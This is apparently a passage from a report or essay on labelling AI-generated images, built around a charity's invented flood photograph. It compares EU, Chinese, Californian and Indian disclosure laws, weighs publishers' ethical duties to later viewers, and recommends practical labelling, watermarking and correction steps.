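Platforms reported removing content about 91 times as often as labelling it. These figures count statements, not separate pictures, so they do not show how many generated pictures were removed for each one labelled. A picture in this category may also have broken a rule unrelated to its origin, and platforms may add many ordinary AI labels without reporting them in the database. Facebook, Instagram and Threads, all owned by Meta, filed about 98% of the statements, so the figures mostly reflect how one company reports its decisions.

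The platform itself initiated about 98% of the decisions, and complaints from users and approved experts led to very few. The charity therefore has little reason to expect that user reports will restore the label on copies of its picture that have lost it.

### Rules on copying in China, California and India

Chinese law covers more of a picture's later circulation. The Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other state bodies issued in March 2025, took effect on 1 September that year. AI services covered by the rules must put a visible label on realistic generated pictures and a hidden one in the file's metadata. If users can download the picture, the downloaded file must also carry the visible label. A user may ask for a copy without the visible label, but the service must first explain the user's own labelling duty and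 then keep a record for at least six months.

Chinese platforms must check uploaded files for hidden labels and tell viewers when a picture is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated. People who post generated content must declare it. Article 10 of the Measures also forbids anyone to maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide the required labels, or to provide tools that help others do so. The Measures set no fine for this. Under Article 13, the authorities punish violations using other laws and regulations, so the penalty depends on which of those applies.

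If the flood picture had carried a required label in China, a supporter who cropped out the label to make relatives believe the woman was real could have broken Article 10. Someone who cropped it out by accident would have a good defence, because the ban covers malicious removal. The blogger would have to declare that the picture was AI-generated when posting it, but could hardly do so without knowing.

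The California AI Transparency Act, as amended in October 2025, mainly regulates AI companies. Since 2 August 2026, providers whose generators have more than a million monthly users have had to offer a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in generated images, video and audio. They must also offer users a visible disclosure, which users can decline. A charity can therefore leave it off without breaking this law, though rules against deceptive fundraising may still apply. Providers can be fined $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

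From 1 January 2027, California will require large platforms to let users see any available information about a file's origin, and will prohibit them from knowingly removing that information if it is technically feasible to keep it. These duties are stronger than the encouragement in the EU guidelines. They apply only to files that still contain the information when they reach the platform, so they would not help with the supporter's screenshot.

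India puts more of the responsibility on online services. Amendments to its Information Technology Rules, in force since 20 February 2026, require services that let people create realistic synthetic media to label it prominently and, where feasible, add permanent metadata. These services must not enable users to remove the label or metadata. Large social media platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answers, and label any synthetic content.

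| Jurisdiction | Who must show people a label? | What does the law do about label removal? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Professional users of AI who publish deep fakes | The Commission encourages hosts to preserve labels |
| China | AI services, platforms and people who post generated content | Forbids anyone to remove required labels maliciously |
| California | Nobody under the AI Transparency Act, though large providers must offer a visible label | Forbids large platforms to strip origin information knowingly, from 2027 |
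| India | Services that create synthetic media, and large social media platforms | Forbids services that create synthetic media to enable removal |

Of the four jurisdictions, only the EU puts the main duty to inform viewers on the organisation that chose to use the picture. That suits the charity's first publication, because the charity knows that the woman is invented and why it generated her. The Chinese and Indian rules suit later copies better, since a platform can check a file that the charity will never see. But they depend on the platform recognising the picture as AI-generated, and in the audits by Indicator and by Rijsbosch and colleagues, platforms often failed to label even files that came straight from the generator.

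## Which disclosure rule should publishers follow?

The flood charity could probably satisfy EU law with a clear caption on its appeal page, even though the caption will be lost when a supporter takes a screenshot of the picture. Under the code of practice by Bontcheva and colleagues, signatories would label the picture itself, but signing is voluntary. Whether the charity should do more than the law requires depends on how responsible publishers are for what other people do with their pictures.

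### Why the duty might outlast publication

The argument for a longer duty has four premises:

1. A publisher that releases a photorealistic picture of something that never happened creates a risk that later viewers will take it for a record.
2. The publisher can foresee that some copies will lose the caption.
3. The publisher can reduce the risk cheaply.
4. Later viewers cannot protect themselves.

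If these are true, the publisher should take the easy precautions before releasing the picture, even if everyone on its mailing list would understand the caption. Drug companies reason the same way when they put child-resistant caps on medicines meant for adults.

Other people would supply false flood pictures without the charity, so it adds to a risk that already exists, though nobody knows by how much. Flash floods struck Nepal on 26 August 2026 and killed at least 616 people. *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* (Borkotoky, 2026) reports that the first misattributed video was online within hours. A week later, Atkinson's *AI content masquerades as Nepal flood disaster coverage* described images and clips that were either AI-generated or showed floods in other countries. The news blogger in the flood example might have used one of those instead. But the blogger was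 not looking for a fake, and used a picture that had come through a family chat from people who trusted one another.

People also misuse real photographs, such as those of foreign floods in the Nepal posts. A fact-checker can correct a misattributed photograph by giving its true date and place, but the charity's AI-generated picture has neither because it doesn't show a real event.

Lead Stories' *FAKE Before And After Images Of Nepal Flood Damage* (2026) covers two AI-generated pictures of a town, supposedly taken before and after the Nepal floods. Full Fact's *Fake image of Nepal house goes viral* (2026) covers a widely seen AI-generated picture of a house that had supposedly survived. A charity that publishes a realistic flood picture during a flood can therefore foresee that some people will pass it off as news. These cases are weaker evidence about honest illustrations, since nothing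 indicates that the Nepal pictures were labelled at first. The AI-generated picture of the pope in a puffer jacket is a closer match, because its maker first posted it where people expected AI art.

Adding words to a picture takes minutes, and the EU's icons are free. A charity may lose more in donations, since people tend to give less when they know that a picture is artificial. But donors who read the caption already know, so any further loss would come from people who would have given because they missed it, and the charity has a weak claim to that money. Searching for copies every week for years would take much more time, and could occupy a small charity's only communications officer.

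Later viewers have some ways to protect themselves in late 2026, so the premise that they cannot is too strong. Full Fact's *Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower* (2026) reports an invisible watermark and several visual glitches in the picture, and Lead Stories used OpenAI's Verify tool to find watermarks in both Nepal pictures. IPTC (2026) expects outside developers to build tools that recognise AI-generated media even after somebody has stripped the metadata. One of the relatives could try such a tool, but would first have to suspect the picture. The Eiffel Tower picture had also already spread widely when Full Fact checked it.

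Labelling a picture can take the publisher less effort than checking it takes all its viewers combined. If a charity needs ten minutes to add a label and each viewer needs two minutes to check the picture, the label saves time overall once six viewers would otherwise have to check.

With that change, the argument supports a strong duty to build precautions into the picture before publication, but gives less support to a duty to track where it circulates afterwards.

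### O'Neill on what an audience needs

The philosopher Onora O'Neill offers a reason for disclosure that does not depend on estimating risks. In *Freedom of the press cannot be unrestricted*, she argues that those who aim to communicate must try to make themselves intelligible to their audience and let the audience assess what they communicate, so that it can judge whether to accept it. O'Neill (2008) adds in *Conceptions of Press Freedom in a Globalising World* that accuracy is not enough, because people also need "context and clues, evidence and qualifications" to judge a claim. O'Neill (2012) holds in *Regulating for Communication* that communication fails if its audience cannot assess it.

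The relatives can understand the cropped flood picture but cannot assess it. They see that a woman is wading through a flood, but they cannot find out who made the picture, what evidence it rests on or what its maker wanted. O'Neill (2013), in *The rights of journalism and the needs of audiences*, a lecture first given in 2011, explains why such information matters. Powerful organisations make mistakes, so audiences need to see their evidence. These organisations also have their own interests, which audiences need to know about. A charity asking for money has an interest, even if it is a good one. Donors learn these things from the caption and the charity's name, but the supporter's screenshot removes both.

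O'Neill states the two standards for the audience a communicator has in mind, which may not include the relatives, so extending the standards to them takes a further argument. O'Neill asks more of powerful organisations because their communication can improve or damage other people's lives, and the picture can affect the relatives whether or not the charity meant them to see it. If the charity asks supporters to share the appeal, their friends and families are already part of its intended audience. The argument for extending the standards is much weaker for a stranger who finds the picture ten years later.

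The same reasoning explains why the charity owes more than the supporter. O'Neill thinks people can tolerate some inaccuracy and exaggeration from individuals who are merely expressing themselves, but assessability matters more as the speaker's power increases. The lecture's examples include the BBC and News International, Rupert Murdoch's newspaper company. A village charity with 200 followers therefore has a lighter duty than an organisation as large as Amnesty.

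### Is the reposter to blame?

A publisher can reply that somebody else removed the caption. Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, quotes a legal principle that supports this defence. According to the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility if the second person intended the harm or recklessly risked it.

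The principle would help the charity if a supporter cropped out a label to fool the relatives, but not if the relatives forwarded the picture, because they did not know what it was. The blogger did not know either, though publishing an unchecked picture as news may have been reckless. The defence is therefore weak against innocent reposting, which the charity can easily foresee. It also concerns criminal guilt, and a person can be careless without being criminally guilty.

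Bazargan-Forward imagines a construction worker who negligently leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight. A vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. The worker remains partly responsible, and if the vandal escapes, the property's owners can demand compensation from the worker. The vandal has committed two wrongs, by damaging the property and by making the worker answerable for the damage.

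On this view, a blogger who recklessly captions an unlabelled picture as news wrongs both the readers and the charity. The charity can justly complain about the blogger and still owe the readers a correction. But Bazargan-Forward assumes in the bulldozer case that the worker has already done something wrong, so the case cannot show that leaving a label off the image is negligent, which the four premises have to establish.

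Bazargan-Forward also gives a reason why the first person is usually less to blame. The risk that person creates is the product of two chances:

chance that someone misuses the picture × chance that the misuse does harm

Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone will publish the unlabelled flood picture as news, and a 50% chance of harm if they do. The charity then creates a 10% risk of harm (0.2 × 0.5), while the person who publishes the false caption creates a 50% risk. If a label cut the chance of misuse to 4%, the charity's risk would fall to 2%. The figures are invented, but they show how a publisher can be less to blame than the reposter and still have good reason to add a label.

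A charity that publishes an AI-generated illustration without a label, hoping supporters will pass it on as real, is more to blame than one that was merely careless. In *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, Blomberg argues that someone who intentionally creates the conditions for another person's free act, and thereby causes it, can be fully blameworthy for that act, though the other person may be blameworthy too. This argument does not cover the careless charity.

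Social media companies share the responsibility for disclosure. In *Commitment online*, Tanesini (2025) argues that several design features of social networking sites make it hard for speakers and audiences to take on commitments to one another. If so, publishers should not count on reposters to keep a caption attached.

### Where the duty stops

The charity can fulfil most of its duty to later viewers before publication by putting a label in the picture. Although copies can circulate for decades, it does not need to know who will see them.

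The charity's duty resumes when it learns of a misuse. O'Neill points out that publishers can no longer excuse an inaccuracy as a mistake once they have noticed it and let it stand. The false caption is the blogger's mistake, but the charity has the original file and can expose the error more easily than anyone else. It should respond to public misuse that it knows about and can reach. It need not search private chats, and it has not failed in its duty if somebody deliberately erases the label.

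Some publishers will object that labels spoil legitimate illustrations. LeeYouk asked people who make social media content about different uses of AI. One preferred supplementary disclosure, to preserve the storytelling, while another proposed stronger labels for realistic images. These are only individual opinions, but publishers can follow both, because the strength of a label can depend on how easily the picture passes for a photograph. A designer can move a label that merely upsets a picture's composition. But the charity should not have wanted an effect that depended on viewers thinking the woman was real.

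### Four rules compared

| Rule | What it prevents | What it permits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Caption rule:** tell the first audience | Mistakes by people who read the caption | Any picture, including realistic ones that mislead once copied | Almost none |
| **Built-in label rule:** put a label in the picture and a machine-readable mark in the file | Most innocent mistakes, unless someone crops out the label | Any picture, however realistic | A less attractive picture, and perhaps fewer donations |
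| **Drawing rule:** use a visibly non-photographic style | Mistaking an illustration for a photograph, even after label loss | Drawings, paintings and animations of any subject | No realism, and sometimes more time and skill |
| **Realism ban:** publish no photorealistic generated picture of a plausible real event | Realistic false evidence of events from this publisher | Drawings, and realistic pictures of impossible scenes | No realistic reconstructions, and few realistic samples |

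The drawing rule covers every generated illustration, including a portrait of an invented nurse. The realism ban covers only pictures of events that could have happened, so it needs a test of plausibility. The European Commission (2026) gives one in its guidelines, which treat dragons, elephants driving cars and people flying without mechanical aids as unrealistic. The Commission uses the test to decide which pictures need a label, but a publisher could also use it to decide which to reject. The nurse's portrait would remain a borderline case, because she could exist but the picture shows no particular event.

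The built-in label rule also gives signatories of the EU code a legal advantage. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate in July 2026. However, the icon alone does not prove compliance, as CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* explains.

Every rule needs some text beside the picture to work for everyone. Blind people often use screen readers, programs that read a page aloud but generally do not read words that are part of an image. A blind person also cannot see that a picture is a drawing. Publishers that follow the built-in label rule or the drawing rule therefore need to add a caption and alternative text, a written description that screen readers can find. An English label may not help a relative who reads only Nepali, and someone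 with poor sight may be unable to read small, pale letters.

The rules also restrict expression to different degrees. O'Neill supports regulating how media organisations work but opposes outside control of what they publish. A labelling rule mostly affects how a publisher presents a picture, whereas the drawing rule and the realism ban limit the pictures themselves. A charity can sensibly adopt either of these limits as its own policy, but a government that imposed the realism ban on everyone would come close to the censorship O'Neill rejects.

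### The rules applied to four pictures

| Picture | Caption rule | Built-in label rule | Drawing rule | Realism ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic flood picture | Publish with the present caption | Add a label to the image and keep the file's marks | Redraw it | Reject it |
| Drawing of an anonymous witness | State what is real and what the artist changed | Add "Drawing", and mention AI if the artist used it | Publish | Publish |
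| Photorealistic reconstruction of an unphotographed event | Describe the evidence beside it | Add "AI reconstruction" | Use a drawing or animation | Reject it |
| AI company's photorealistic sample | Name the model in the caption | Add "AI-generated" and mark the file | Reject it | Allow it only if the scene is not a plausible event |

The witness drawing meets every rule but can still mislead. The flood charity's wording, "This woman is not a real person", would be wrong here because a real woman gave the testimony. A better caption is "Drawing of a real witness. We changed her face and clothes." Viewers may also treat a scar or a uniform in the drawing as part of her testimony, so the publisher should ask her to check the drawing. If a person drew the picture by hand, an AI label would be false. Two of the people LeeYouk interviewed preferred human illustrators in an exercise about choosing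 news pictures.

Suppose a newspaper has accounts from five villagers who saw officials leave a floodgate open at night, but has no photographs. A photorealistic reconstruction would have to show the officials' faces and the positions of their hands, even if no witness described them. Viewers would know from the label "AI reconstruction" that no camera was there, but not which details the software had invented. A drawing can leave the faces blank and include only what the witnesses agree on. The European Commission makes a similar distinction in its guidelines, accepting the science presenter's glacier background but treating AI-made misrepresentations of events in documentaries as likely to mislead. The drawing rule therefore works best for the floodgate story, as long as the newspaper also publishes its evidence.

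An AI company cannot use a drawing to show how realistic its pictures look. The built-in label rule suits this kind of sample because a label does not weaken the demonstration. The company should still choose a subject that will do little harm if somebody crops out the label. An elephant driving a car can demonstrate realistic skin, light and metal as well as a burning hospital can. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, notes that the code encourages AI companies to let users add a visible label in the software. A company could use that function on its own samples.

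No single rule suits all four pictures, so publishers should use the drawing rule for pictures of real or plausible events and the built-in label rule when a picture must be realistic to serve its purpose, with a caption in both cases. The realism ban makes sense for newsrooms, picture agencies and human rights groups, because they need people to trust their photographs as evidence. They would need an exception for reports about fakes, with a label on the image. For most other publishers, a complete ban would rule out useful samples and add little protection. This recommendation is a judgement, since none of the experiments compared the four rules.

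### The flood picture, from first idea to correction

| Step | Decision | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to generate | Look for a safe photograph first | Judgement |
| Style | Use a drawing if the appeal needs a person | Limited evidence that viewers prefer stylised pictures, and judgement |
| Label wording | State that the flood is real and the woman is invented | Evidence that origin labels can cast doubt on true claims, and judgement about the words |
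| Label position | Put it beside the woman and repeat it in the caption | Evidence that people miss captions, and judgement about the exact place |
| File marks | Keep every mark and test the published file | Evidence from audits and fact-checks |
| Source page | Keep it online after the appeal ends | Judgement |
| Reuse terms | Require the label and forbid use as news | Judgement |
| Correction | Respond to public misuse the charity knows about | Evidence that false flood pictures appear quickly, and judgement about how much to do |

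The charity should first decide what the picture has to show. If donors only need to see that the village flooded, staff can photograph the street without people. If the appeal needs a person, the charity should ask whether any villager wants to appear, perhaps from behind. It should consider a generated picture only if it cannot find a safe photograph.

A drawing of the woman with her cooking pot is safer than a realistic picture. Staff who were in the village should still check the depth of the water, the clothes and the houses, because a drawing can exaggerate just as easily. The caption could read "Drawing made with AI. The flood is real, but this woman is invented to protect the people we help."

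If the charity's trustees insist on the photorealistic version, the label has to do more.

The label should read "AI-generated. Real flood, invented woman." *More Human or More AI?* (2026) reports that people consistently associate the term "AI-generated" with AI involvement, so it is a good choice for stating a picture's origin. But the term may also make some donors doubt the flood, so the label should say that the flood is real. The EU icon could replace "AI-generated." PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026) mentions research in which readers' trust was lower with long disclosures than with brief ones, so the privacy reason belongs in the caption.

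The charity could test the label by showing the picture for a few seconds to ten people outside the organization, then asking whether the flood happened and whether the woman exists. Ten people are too few to measure how often donors would misunderstand, but enough to reveal a confusing phrase.

The disclosure label should go across the water beside the woman's waist, where someone who crops the picture to show her will probably keep it. A label in the corner is tidier but easier to crop out. PPC Land reports that, under the Commission's guidance, the icon must remain visible when people reshare or download the content, which is a reason to put the label in the image itself rather than in a website overlay. The letters should be legible when the picture appears as a small preview in a chat. In a social media post, the disclosure belongs in the first line of text, before the "more" button.

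The charity should keep the Content Credentials and the invisible watermark, record the AI origin in the file's ordinary metadata, and check that all these marks are still in the image on its own page. The relatives will not see them, but the Nepal and Eiffel Tower cases show that a watermark can help a fact-checker establish where a picture came from after it has spread.

Publishers should keep a permanent source page for the picture, with the original file, the caption, the reason for using AI and the evidence for the flood. A short web address in the label would let people who see a copy find the page, but only those who visit it would get the context and evidence that O'Neill thinks audiences need.

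Publishing the full prompt is optional. Among the people LeeYouk interviewed, one considered prompts proprietary creative work, another feared that others would misuse them, and a third valued them as a record of the maker's intent. The charity can summarise the prompt instead, for example "We asked for waist-deep water because our staff measured a depth of one metre." A donor can check that more easily than a long list of lighting instructions.

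The reuse terms should let newspapers reprint only the labelled file, with its caption, and should forbid anyone to present the picture as a record of an event. The press pack should not include an unlabelled version. For supporters, a request such as "Please share our post instead of taking a screenshot" is enough. According to Garina, the Commission's draft guidelines encouraged people who merely receive AI-generated content to preserve its labels, so the request adds little to what supporters were already encouraged to do.

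These terms may be hard to enforce. PPC Land cites a law firm's warning that calling a work "generated" may imply that it has no human author, in which case copyright would not protect it. The charity might then have a claim only against people who had agreed to its terms. The charity could still quote the terms to the blogger to make clear how it meant people to use the picture.

**Correction after misuse.** The charity could run a reverse image search the day after publication, a week later and at the end of the appeal. If it finds the blog, it should send the blogger the source page and ask for a correction in the article itself. If the blogger does not reply within a day, the charity should report the post to the platform, send the original file to a fact-checker and publish its own correction. Any copy of the image in that correction should have "False caption" written across it, so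 that people cannot take another clean copy from there.

Speed matters because outside checks take time. After the Nepal floods, Lead Stories published its check of the before-and-after pictures on the second day, AAP its article on the seventh, and Full Fact its check of the house on the 20th. The charity can act faster because it already knows where its picture came from. If the false version keeps spreading, the charity should replace the realistic picture on its own page with the drawing, so that new visitors don't copy the realistic one.
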